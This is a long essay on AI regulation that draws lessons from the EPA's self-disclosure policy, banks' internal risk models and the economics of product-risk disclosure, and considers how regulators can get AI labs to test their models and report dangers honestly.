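Employees often break rules without their company's approval. An engineer might skip a test to meet a deadline. The engineer couldn't pay more than a tiny part of a $40 million fine, so the law fines the company and relies on it to police its staff. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen proposed in 1994 that the company's fine should depend on how hard it tries to police them, and in 1997 Arlen and Reinier Kraakman extended the analysis to employees whose actions harm the environment. If the fine ignored that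 effort, a company that watched its staff closely could pay more in fines than one that didn't, because it had found more violations.

A regulator could fine an AI lab less for skipping a test if the lab's own monitoring caught the lapse than if a journalist did. But the regulator would have to judge how good the monitoring was, which is harder than checking whether a test took place.

### The EPA Audit Policy

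The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a self-reporting scheme since 1995. It grew out of a dispute over companies that had discovered that apparently harmless practices caused illegal emissions, and had reported this to regulators. Regulators imposed large fines for violations they might never have found on their own, and companies demanded protection. The best-known case involved the brewer Coors in Colorado.

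Several states responded before EPA did. Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993. Such laws keep a company's confidential environmental audits out of court and away from its opponents in lawsuits. Other states granted immunity from penalties to companies that reported and corrected their violations. By August 2001, according to the EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico cite, five states had only privilege laws, Rhode Island had only an immunity law, and 20 states had both. EPA considered these laws far too broad and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that adopted them.

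EPA's own Audit Policy offers less. The agency divides a fine into two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the law, such as the money it saved by not installing a filter. The other, the gravity component, punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. EPA waives the whole gravity component if the company meets nine conditions, and 75% of it if the only condition the company misses is finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program. EPA may still recover the company's gain. It also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify, and not to ask routinely for their audit reports.

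The company must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it. A violation counts as discovered once any officer, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to think it may have occurred. In most cases the company has 60 days from discovery to correct the problem, and it must prevent a recurrence and cooperate with EPA. It must also disclose the violation before EPA or another regulator would probably have found it anyway.

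EPA does not lower the penalty for a self-reported violation if it caused serious actual harm or may have presented "an imminent and substantial endangerment". It also excludes repeat violations, so a company can't break the same rule every year and get a lower penalty each time by reporting itself. Violations that a company finds through monitoring required by law don't qualify either. If an AI regulator copied this last condition, a lab would not get a lower penalty for reporting a danger that it found in a mandatory safety test.

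A company can't enforce any of this in court, because the policy is only guidance on how EPA's own staff should use their discretion.

### What companies confessed to

EPA announced that, by October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. To see what kinds of violations were disclosed, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases that EPA brought through ordinary enforcement in the same years.

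Failures to report, notify or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but only 17.0% of those that EPA found itself. The average fine per violation, before any discount, was $5,674 for disclosed violations. It was $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in those it took to court. In one case, the telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites.

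EPA's way of calculating the discount may explain much of this. Let x be the gravity component's share of the fine. A company that confesses and gets the full discount pays (1 − x)F, while one that stays silent expects to pay pF. It is better off confessing if

$$x > 1 - p$$

A company with a 25% chance of being caught should confess only if the gravity component is more than 75% of the fine, whatever the size of the fine. A company that fails to file a form saves little money, so the gravity component is nearly the whole fine. One that fails to install pollution controls may save millions, and EPA can still demand all of that back if it confesses. GTE gained only $52,264, and EPA waived the other $2.38 million, or 98% of the fine. GTE therefore had reason to confess if it thought its chance of being caught was more than about 2%.

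Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, the discount for self-reporting would depend on the chance of detection. If that chance were 25%, every company that reported itself would get 75% off its penalty, however serious its violation. The EPA gives a larger discount for many paperwork violations and may give a much smaller one for emissions violations.

Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation properly, because they had a breakdown of the fine for only eight cases. They offer several others. Reporting failures may be cheaper to find. A company might also confess to small violations to distract inspectors from large ones, which Kaplow and Shavell's checks on lesser confessions are meant to prevent. Lawsuits may also make disclosure cost most where the violation is most serious, as in the table above. As Pfaff and Sanchirico read the law, private plaintiffs generally can't sue over a reporting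 failure that a company has disclosed and corrected, but they have a better chance of recovering damages for harm from illegal emissions.

Companies have since disclosed a wider range of violations. In the 1990s, 72% of disclosed violations fell under the law that requires companies to tell authorities and the public about hazardous chemicals, and 0.2% fell under the Clean Air Act. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* puts those shares at about 55% and 17% for all disclosures since 1995, which cover nearly 28,000 facilities. The shares don't show how serious the violations were, because a company can also break the Clean Air Act by failing to file a report.

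### Do inspections produce confessions?

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, companies confess because they fear getting caught, so more inspections should produce more confessions. Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it and had been caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. He found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the policy. Large companies used it more than small ones, mostly to disclose violations of reporting rules. Stretesky concluded that agencies can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

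Short and Toffel reached the opposite conclusion in *Turning Themselves In*. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or if EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. They also found some evidence that state immunity laws encourage disclosure, but none that privilege laws do. That difference makes sense because immunity lowers the penalty for violations a company discloses, while privilege mainly protects its audit documents and so also makes it safer to say nothing.

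The choice of comparison group may explain the conflict over inspections. Regulators had already caught every company in Stretesky's control group, and many of those companies had probably been inspected, which would make it hard to detect any effect of inspections on confession. Stretesky and Gabriel used a similar comparison in 2005, but looked at inspection levels across whole industries and regions. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that Stretesky and Gabriel found companies more likely to disclose Clean Air Act violations where those levels were high. On balance, the evidence suggests that companies confess more when they expect inspectors to visit, although none of these studies assigned inspections at random.

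### What happened after the confession

In their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short found that companies that had disclosed their own violations had better compliance records afterwards. But inspectors also visited these companies less often and may have found fewer violations as a result, so the better records don't necessarily show that the companies became safer.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) used a better measure, the number of toxic releases caused by abnormal events such as ruptured tanks. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The full sample contained 19,986 facilities, only some of which had to report toxic releases.

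After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer abnormal releases than matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with a previous average of 1.7. They also received 17% fewer Clean Air Act inspections. Both declines occurred mainly at facilities with clean records over the previous two years, where releases and inspections each fell by 23%. Facilities with recent violations showed no clear change in either.

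Matching can't rule out that a facility disclosed its violations because new managers had already decided to clean it up. The facilities also report their own releases. Still, the results suggest that regulators can learn something useful when a company with a good record discloses a violation, but little when a company with a bad record does.

EPA does not promise fewer inspections in return for disclosure. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward, but another would be more suspicious, reasoning that a company that makes one mistake is probably making others.

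Kaplow and Shavell's formula supports the second inspector's view. A company that pays almost nothing for a paperwork violation should face nearly as many inspections as one that reports nothing. Otherwise, it could reduce its inspections by confessing to something trivial. A company's past record can justify somewhat fewer inspections, but such a confession alone shouldn't.

### The policy in 2025 and 2026

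EPA has automated much of the scheme, and since 2015 companies have filed most disclosures through a website. If a company reports a violation of the chemical reporting law and certifies that it meets all nine conditions, the system closes the case automatically with no penalty. For other violations, Kirkland explains, the company gets a letter saying that EPA will decide whether it qualifies if and when the agency considers taking action. Companies are therefore sure of the outcome for routine paperwork violations but not for potentially more serious ones.

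In June 2022, EPA's inspector general found that the agency had no reliable way to spot the serious cases among these disclosures. Most regional offices screened disclosures for crimes and imminent hazards inconsistently or not at all, and some staff didn't know who was responsible for screening. EPA agreed to issue guidance, train its staff and measure the program's effects.

The scheme's terms have hardly changed since, and EPA says it is giving the scheme "renewed emphasis". In August 2025, *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) told companies that the agency seemed to prefer voluntary disclosure and help with compliance to adversarial enforcement. A year later, *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) reported that the agency was retreating from its role in protecting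 clean air and water.

These two policies work against each other. If the chance of detection falls from 25% to 10%, a company facing a $40 million fine will pay at most $4 million to settle, even if disclosure costs it nothing else. Under EPA's formula, it will report itself only if the gravity component exceeds 90% of the fine. Weaker enforcement should therefore leave EPA with even more disclosures of paperwork violations and fewer of serious ones.

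### Minor faults and grave dangers

If an AI regulator copied the Audit Policy, labs would probably report many late forms and few dangerous models. A lab loses little by admitting that it filed a form late, so the regulator doesn't need to waive the whole penalty to get the report. With a small fixed penalty, labs would still report late forms and would have more reason to file on time.

Waiving the whole fine may not be enough to get a lab to report a dangerous model. If reporting would cost the lab $100 million in sales, and staying silent carries a 25% chance of losing those sales anyway and paying a $40 million fine, then silence has an expected cost of $35 million. Even with a full waiver, the regulator would have to pay the lab another $65 million to make reporting worthwhile. EPA wouldn't offer even the waiver, because it excludes violations that may have presented an imminent and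 substantial endangerment. A model that can break into well-defended networks might well fall under a similar exclusion.

Regulators could reasonably exclude serious harm that has already happened from the discount. Such harm is often hard to hide, and if the chance of detection is 90%, a company facing a $40 million fine needs only a 10% discount to come forward, before counting its other costs. Voters would also object if a company that had injured people paid nothing. Both arguments are weaker for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Outsiders may have little chance of discovering it, so the lab needs a larger discount, and an early report could still prevent the harm.

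An AI regulator should therefore base the exclusion on what the lab did after it found the danger. A lab that reports promptly and holds the model back should get the largest discount, however grave the danger, while one that releases the model and reports the danger only after an accident should get little or none. The worst dangers would also need a deadline much shorter than 21 days, since a lab that finds one a month before release could otherwise wait until the final days before release to report it.

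The regulator should also avoid judging such a scheme by the number of reports it receives, as EPA did when it announced its totals for 1999. It could instead compare the faults that labs report with those its own auditors find. If auditors keep finding dangerous models while labs keep reporting late paperwork, the discounts for reporting dangerous models are too small.

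## Reports that rest on the firm's own tests

A lab usually decides which tests to run and which results to disclose, so a clean report may mean only that the lab didn't look hard for problems. Bank regulators have relied on banks' own risk estimates for years and have enough data to show how banks respond.

### Banks that grade their own loans

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, a loan to a safe company required as much capital as a loan to a risky one. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needs, and because capital is expensive, the bank gains by estimating low.

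Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 chose the new approach, and these made about half the loans. Supervisors had to approve every model and worked through each bank's portfolios over several years. In the meantime, a company might borrow from two of these banks, one that had already moved the loan's portfolio to the new approach and one that had not. Both banks estimated the company's risk of default, but only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital it needed.

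For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements. For a typical loan, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates, which would have required €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans. An earlier version of the study by Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates, a large gap when the median estimate is 0.38%.

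The banks seem to have known these loans were risky, because they charged interest rates on them at least as high as on the other loans. The underestimates were also worst at the banks that gained most from them, such as those short of capital.

Bank staff could have produced these underestimates without falsifying figures. Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in a borrower's estimated default risk when an existing loan moved to the new approach. But for loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before it. Many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so they could make many choices that were each defensible but too optimistic in total, and an inspector looking for fraud would probably have found little.

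In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, which allows a different comparison. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates that 15 banks gave regulators for the same loans between 2010 and 2013, using 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than the other banks in the same loan. The gap in the estimated probability of default was as large as one percentage point. A gap of that size is enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by a third, and capital requirements are based on that value.

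The pattern held after Plosser and Santos allowed for permanent differences between banks, and it was stronger for large loans and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. These findings suggest that banks with little capital were not simply more optimistic. Their estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates they set. Some of the disagreement between banks' estimates is innocent, though. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces part of it to differences between the banks' credit models.

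Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied how often banks' trading losses exceed the banks' own forecasts. A bank's trading model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed only rarely, say on one day in 100. If losses exceed the forecast on ten days out of 250 instead of two or three, the bank has probably understated its risk. Behn and colleagues cite the study's results as confirmation, in a different setting, of the German findings on lending.

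All three studies compared the banks' estimates with either actual losses or another bank's estimate of the same risk. An AI regulator will often have neither. If a lab puts the chance that its model causes a catastrophe at one in 10,000, years without a catastrophe will not show whether the true figure was one in 100. The regulator could still ask several evaluators to assess the same model independently and compare their estimates, as Plosser and Santos did with banks.

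### Fining bad forecasts and limiting the gain

In 1995 the US Federal Reserve asked for comments on pre-commitment, a scheme devised by two of its economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien. Under the scheme, a bank states the most it expects its trading to lose over the next quarter and holds enough capital to cover that loss. If it loses more, it pays a fine. The regulator never has to examine the bank's model.

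Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of losing $100 million in a quarter and will otherwise lose no more than $40 million. Capital costs it 2% a quarter, so it saves $1.2 million by stating a limit of $40 million instead of $100 million. But if the fine for exceeding the stated limit is $30 million, the expected fine is $1.5 million, and the bank is better off stating the true figure.

Now suppose the bank is worth only $110 million. After losing $100 million, it can pay only $10 million of the fine. The expected penalty falls to $0.5 million, and the bank understates its risk. A bank worth less than $100 million has nothing left to pay the fine after the loss, so the scheme fails for the banks most likely to collapse.

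An AI regulator could ask a lab to forecast how many fraud cases its model will cause in a year and fine it for each case above the forecast. That might work well, because fraud is common enough to count and the lab could afford the fines. It would not work for catastrophes, because the penalty cap means the lab would lose little by giving a low forecast.

Bank regulators later limited what banks could gain from low estimates. The final Basel III rules include an output floor, which stops a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard method and must hold capital equal to 8% of them. However low its models' estimates are, they can cut its capital requirement from €8 billion to no less than €5.8 billion. The European Union's 2024 banking law phases the floor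 in, setting it at 55% for 2026 and the full 72.5% from 2030. Britain has postponed its version until January 2027.

The floor also gives honest banks less reason to choose safe loans, because a bank whose loans really are safe enough to justify €5 billion of capital must still hold €5.8 billion. The equivalent for AI would be a set of safeguards that every large lab must adopt even if its tests find nothing. Labs would then gain less from falsely reassuring test results, but they would also have less reason to build models that need fewer safeguards.

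### When closer monitoring produces less information

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows that a regulator can be better off not reading every risk model a bank has built, even if it could do so at no cost. A bank that expects the regulator to see everything may build less informative models.

In their example, a bank needs permission to invest $1 in a project that will return either $2 or nothing. The project's chance of success depends on which of four equally likely situations the bank is in. The bank owes $1 to its creditors, who bear part of the loss if the project fails, so shareholders sometimes gain from a project that loses money overall.

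| Situation | Chance of success | Total gain or loss ($) | Shareholders' gain or loss ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.20 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | +0.60 | +0.60 |

The bank can build a precise model, which identifies the situation, or a rough one, which shows only whether the bank is in situation 1. If the regulator sees everything and the bank builds the precise model, the regulator will allow the project only in situation 4, and shareholders can expect to gain 15 cents. With the rough model, the regulator will allow the project in situations 2, 3 and 4, because the project makes money on average across them, and shareholders can expect to gain 18.5 cents. The bank therefore builds only the rough model. The total expected gain, counting creditors as well, is 5 cents.

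If the regulator promises not to look for a second model, the bank builds both. It shows the regulator the rough one to get permission, then uses the precise one to avoid investing in situation 3, where its shareholders would lose money. The total expected gain doubles to 10 cents, which is still below the 15 cents the regulator could achieve if it had the precise model.

If the bank owes only 80 cents, its shareholders have less to gain from bad projects. They expect 15 cents from the precise model and 12.5 cents from the rough one, even if the regulator sees everything. The bank will therefore build the precise model either way, and the regulator should look at its results.

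More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from better information, and that lighter monitoring helps only in between. A bank that gains a great deal will produce the information even if the regulator sees it. A bank that gains very little would produce it only if the regulator hardly ever looked, and the regulator would then learn almost nothing from it.

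Labs have strong commercial reasons to find out how well their models write code or find software flaws, so a regulator can probably demand those results without discouraging the tests. Labs gain much less from learning whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. By Leitner and Yilmaz's logic, a regulator should look closely at those results too, since there is little useful testing to discourage.

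Their case for looking away also assumes that the firm will use its private knowledge in ways that help others. In the example, the bank avoids situation 3 because its shareholders would lose money, but it still invests in situation 2, where only its creditors lose. A lab that privately learns its model is a danger to others may likewise release it. A regulator should therefore be most reluctant to look away when a danger would mainly hurt people outside the lab.

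### Why a lab might not run the test

A lab can also choose not to find out whether its model is dangerous. Take the lab whose model can break into well-defended networks, but suppose it has not yet tested for this. One in five such models is dangerous, and a thorough test costs $2 million. If the lab finds the danger and reports it, the delay and safeguards cost it $130 million. If it finds the danger and keeps quiet, it can add a few hasty safeguards and expects to pay $30 million for accidents. If it never finds out, it adds no safeguards and expects to pay $50 million.

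Suppose also that a dangerous model does a further $400 million of harm that the lab never pays for. The hasty safeguards reduce that to $240 million, and a full three-month hold prevents all of it.

| Rule | Does the lab test? | Lab's expected cost ($ millions) | Expected unpaid harm to others ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test optional, results private | Yes | 8 | 48 |
| Test optional, lab must report results | No | 10 | 80 |
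| Test required, lab must report results | Yes | 28 | 0 |

When results are private, testing costs the lab $2 million plus a one-in-five chance of losing $30 million, and it is worth the money. If the law makes the lab report what it finds, and the regulator can catch every lie, the possible loss rises to $130 million and the lab is better off not testing. The duty to report then increases the harm to others, because the lab no longer adds even the hasty safeguards.

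The regulator could restore the lab's incentive to test by paying it $90 million for each danger it reports, nearly as much as the $100 million it would have to pay if it could not catch lies. Good audits remove the rent for telling the truth, but if testing is optional, the lab can demand almost the same amount for running tests.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes the same problem for firms that sell risky products to consumers. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers are wary of firms that publish nothing, but they can't tell whether such a firm has hidden a bad result or never ran a test. This encourages firms to test, because a good result lets them avoid suspicion and a bad one does little damage if they hide it.

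Mandatory disclosure removes both reasons to test, so firms test less, although customers learn everything that firms do find. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In a version of their model with a straight-line demand curve and mandatory disclosure, a test is worth half as much to the firm as to society, so firms skip every test that costs more than half its value to society.

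This argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI than for consumer products. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the extra tests benefit the public because firms publish more good news, which leads customers to buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. An AI regulator mainly needs the bad news, which labs would still hide. Many of the people a dangerous model could hurt also aren't its customers, so they can't protect themselves by refusing to buy it.

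Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for all the harm it causes even if it was careful, removes the difference between the two rules. Customers who know they will get full compensation don't need to know the risk, so a firm neither gains nor loses by disclosing it. But a lab could not pay full compensation for a catastrophe.

### Fining firms for not knowing

Even a firm with no duty to report may avoid testing, because a test leaves a record and employees know about it. For example, a factory owner may prefer not to find out that a smokestack filter is faulty if the finding could reach the regulator. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) works out how fines should take this reluctance into account.

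In one of their examples, the regulator has a 30% chance of catching a violation if the firm has investigated it and a 15% chance if it has not. If the violation does $20 million of harm, the regulator must set the fine at $66.7 million so that a firm that has investigated expects to pay $20 million. With that fine, a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only $10 million.

Suppose an investigation costs $1 million, one factory in four has the violation, and fixing it costs $12 million. Every factory should investigate and fix any violation it finds, because this costs $4 million per factory on average and prevents $5 million of harm. But the firm does nothing, because its expected fine is only $2.5 million.

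The solution is to double the fine for firms that have not investigated, to $133.3 million. A firm then expects to pay $5 million if it doesn't investigate, so it investigates. Criminal law often does the reverse and punishes people more severely if they knew what they were doing. Pfaff and Sanchirico would have the regulator fine a firm more for not knowing about any problem that it would have fixed had it known.

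A regulator may not know whether a firm investigated, but it can often tell from how it discovered the violation. Suppose 70% of the investigating firms that it catches are caught through a revealing document, compared with 20% of the others. The regulator could then charge one and a third times the harm when it finds such a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't. Both kinds of firm would expect to pay exactly the harm they caused. (Pfaff and Sanchirico print "one-third" for the lower fine, but the sums work only with one and a third.)

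For an AI lab, this would mean a smaller fine if the regulator finds the danger in the lab's own test records. A lab could abuse that by keeping records of superficial tests, so the regulator would have to judge whether the testing was serious. The highest fines may also exceed the penalty cap. In the lab example, a fine of eight times the $400 million harm would be $3.2 billion.

### Requiring the test

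A regulator can avoid many of these problems by making the test compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control how much firms tested.

In the lab example, a lab that skips a compulsory test saves an average of $18 million. If a lab caught skipping must run the test and pay a $1 million fine, the regulator has to check 95% of labs to make skipping unprofitable. These checks may be cheap, because the regulator only has to establish whether the test took place. If each check costs $100,000, checking every lab would cost $100,000 per model, while paying $90 million for each reported danger would cost an average of $18 million per model.

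A compulsory test covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their mattresses withstand a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. AI models change much faster than bicycles, so a list of required tests could be out of date within months. The list also gives labs no reason to look for other dangers, so the regulator would still need higher fines for labs that failed to look.

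A lab might also run a compulsory test halfheartedly or repeat it until the model passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the lab runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 67%. A regulator can prevent this by requiring labs to register each test before they run it, as drug companies do with their trials.

Firms may test too much even if they can't hide the failures. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that pays for tests until it gets approval or gives up. If the firm would get nearly all the benefits of a good product and bear none of the harm from a bad one, it tests for too long, hoping for a run of favorable results. Henry and colleagues recommend making such a firm liable for harm. If most of the benefits would go to other people, the firm gives up too early,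 and the regulator should make approval easier. A stricter approval standard can therefore discourage tests of useful products.

### Testing first and deciding later

Labs and regulators may also disagree honestly about how dangerous a model is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a regulator should do when developers expect less harm from their models than society does, and the regulator can't tell how much less.

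Economists usually recommend taxing a harmful product by the amount of harm it does. Suppose an AI model is worth $30 to each user. The regulator expects each user to cause $50 of harm to other people, while the developer expects only $5. If the developer pays a tax afterwards equal to the actual harm, it expects to make $25 per user and releases the model to everyone, though the regulator would have stopped the release.

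The regulator could instead charge the $50 in advance, which would prevent a general release. But it may want the developer to try the model on a small number of people, because the trial might show that the model is safe. Under the same tax, a developer that is confident of good results will choose a larger trial than one that has doubts, so no single tax is right for both. The regulator could adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, but it would have to charge optimists more, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

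In Guerreiro and colleagues' solution, the regulator allows a full release if the model's value to users exceeds all the harm the regulator expects. Otherwise, it allows a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the model or order its withdrawal. The regulator never has to ask what the developer believes. In the paper, every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each one wants a trial at least as large as the limit and goes up to it.

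The best limit on the number of users is

$$\mu = \kappa\left(\alpha\Lambda\frac{N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

as long as this is no more than κ, the number of users at which a trial is certain to produce useful information. N is the whole population. With fewer than κ users, the chance of learning something is (μ/κ)^α, where α is less than 1. Λ compares the expected future gain per person from having the information with the expected cost of exposing one more person to the model now.

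Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 10 million, α is 0.5 and the regulator puts Λ at 0.04. The best trial then has 400,000 users and a 20% chance of producing useful information. A developer that puts Λ at 0.1 would prefer a trial with 2.5 million users. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's preference, because it can stop the trial at 400,000.

At the second stage, the regulator does whatever seems best given the results, so the rule doesn't depend on it keeping a promise to ignore what it has learned. The rule also works if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause, because it doesn't rely on making them pay.

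The trial depends on the regulator being able to reverse a release. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a product does no further harm once the regulator withdraws it. A lab can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded. If a release can't be reversed, the trial has no value, and the regulator must decide at once whether to allow the AI model, using only what it already knows.

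The trial must also be able to reveal the danger. Suppose one user in a million would use the model for a serious attack. A trial with 400,000 ordinary users has about a 33% chance of including such a person, and one with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real example of their first stage. But that release was aimed at people who defend computer systems, so it reveals little about what attackers would do with the model. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so that a small trial can do only a little damage, but a single user of a sufficiently dangerous AI model could do a great deal.

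Guerreiro and colleagues present their rule as a way for regulators and developers to learn together, which they distinguish from the older problem of getting a firm to reveal what it knows. They think holding developers liable for harm works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risks. In their model, everyone sees the results of the trial, but in practice a lab would probably run the trial and keep the usage records, so the regulator would still need a way to get the lab to report them honestly.

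## Paying with legal protection and lighter rules

A legislature that won't pay labs for reporting dangerous models must offer them something else or do without the reports. Amador and Bagwell worked out how Baron and Myerson's scheme changes if the regulator can neither pay nor tax the firm. The regulator can then only decide which quantities the firm may sell, and the firm picks the most profitable one. Under fairly broad conditions, the best rule is a price cap, which also acts as a minimum quantity because customers buy more at a lower price.

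In the two-cost example, such a regulator has no reason to ask the firm about its costs. Suppose customers will pay 10 − q for one more unit of the firm's output, and each unit costs 2 or 4 to produce (in millions of dollars, as before). With a price cap of 4, a firm of either type sells 6 units. The high-cost firm breaks even and the low-cost firm earns 12, an information rent that customers pay through the price. Customers gain 18, compared with the public's average of 20 under the best menu with payments. Adding a second permitted quantity wouldn't help, because a low-cost firm would choose it only if it could sell less at a higher price.

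A cap of 2 would drive the high-cost firm out of business. Customers would gain 32 if the firm's costs were low and nothing if they were high, or 16 on average. Amador and Bagwell show that shutting out some high-cost firms can be the best policy in other cases. But if the service is essential, the regulator must set the cap where even the least efficient firm breaks even. The counterpart for AI is a single safety standard, set so that the least efficient lab the regulator wants in the market can just afford it.

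A single standard works much worse when what a lab is hiding is how dangerous its model is. If a lab gets nothing for reporting a dangerous model, it will report that the model is safe, so the regulator will have to hold back every model or none.

### Benefits other than cash

Legal benefits have an advantage over cash because they can be worth more to a lab with a dangerous model than to one with a safe model. In the running example, the lab whose model can break into networks needs at least $100 million to report that ability, but a lab with a safe model will claim danger for anything above $120 million. A legal benefit worth little to the safe lab doesn't tempt it to raise a false alarm.

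Immunity from fines is the clearest case, because a lab that has broken no rule gains nothing from it. The treasury loses the fines it would have collected. Several American states have offered such immunity for environmental violations, and a White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. But immunity only cancels a penalty that the law created, so it can't make up for three months of lost sales.

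A limit on civil liability can be worth much more, since it can also cover harm from the lab's other models. A lab that makes dangerous models gains more from the limit because those models lead to more lawsuits, and the people who would have sued bear the cost.

Confidentiality keeps a lab from losing customers over its report, but it harms those customers and anyone else who could have taken precautions. A lab with a real danger gains more from secrecy than one that raised a false alarm, because outsiders could confirm a real danger and sue, while a lab that raised a false alarm could later clear its name. But secrecy also reduces what a lab loses by raising a false alarm.

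How much a lab gains from lighter rules depends on which rules the regulator waives. Every lab saves about the same amount if it can skip a routine report. A rule that makes labs block suspicious requests costs more to follow if the model is good at breaking into networks, so a lab with a dangerous model would gain more from an exemption. Granting that exemption would remove the safeguard where it is most useful to the public. Regulators should therefore waive paperwork and keep the safeguards.

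Faster approval works much like cash, because releasing a model a month earlier is worth $40 million to the lab in the example whether or not the model is dangerous. Faster approval is worth more to a lab with a dangerous model only if that lab would otherwise face a longer review. The public bears the risk of a hasty decision, and other labs may have to wait longer if the same officials review their models.

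A combination of these benefits can work when cash fails, such as when the lab needs $125 million to report the danger. Suppose that lab expects to lose $60 million in lawsuits over its older models, while a lab with safe models expects to lose $6 million. The regulator offers protection from those lawsuits and approves the next model two months early, which is worth $80 million to either lab. The package is worth $140 million to the lab with the dangerous model, so it reports the danger. The package is worth only $86 million to the other lab, which would lose $120 million by raising a false alarm. The government spends nothing, but people injured by the older models lose up to $60 million.

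### Letting labs choose their own rules

In March 2026 the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argued in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that current AI laws are fragmented and largely incoherent, and that uniform disclosure rules produce paperwork without revealing which companies are risky. He also thinks some rules backfire. Illinois bans AI hiring tools that have discriminatory effects, and Fryer writes that companies he works with have dropped algorithms that chose more on merit than human recruiters did, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. This is one adviser's anecdotal account, and it concerns hiring tools rather than frontier models.

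Fryer would let companies choose between two tracks. On the open track, a company follows lighter rules but shows everything to a certified auditor. On the closed track, it shows the auditor nothing but is strictly liable for harm, with penalties that match the full cost to society. The idea is that a company with something to hide will fear the auditor more than the damages, so choosing the closed track will reveal that it is hiding something.

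Let a be the cost of the open track's rules and audit, p the chance that the auditor finds a danger, and L what the lab loses if that happens. Let h_S and h_R be the damages that a safe lab and a risky lab expect to pay on the closed track. If labs on the open track pay no damages, the tracks separate the two types when

$$a \le h_S \qquad \text{(a safe lab chooses openness)}$$

$$h_R \le a + pL \qquad \text{(a risky lab chooses liability)}$$

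Suppose the open track costs $10 million, the auditor finds 90% of dangers, and a lab loses $300 million if it is caught with one. An accident would do $20 billion of damage. The chance of an accident is one in 1,000 for a safe lab and one in 100 for a risky lab, so on the closed track the safe lab expects to pay $20 million and the risky lab $200 million.

| Situation (costs in $ millions) | Safe lab, open track | Safe lab, closed track | Risky lab, open track | Risky lab, closed track | What the labs choose |
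|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good audits, damages paid in full | 10 | 20 | 280 | 200 | Safe lab open, risky lab closed |
| Auditor finds half of dangers | 10 | 20 | 160 | 200 | Both open |
| Lab can pay at most $5 billion | 10 | 5 | 280 | 50 | Both closed |

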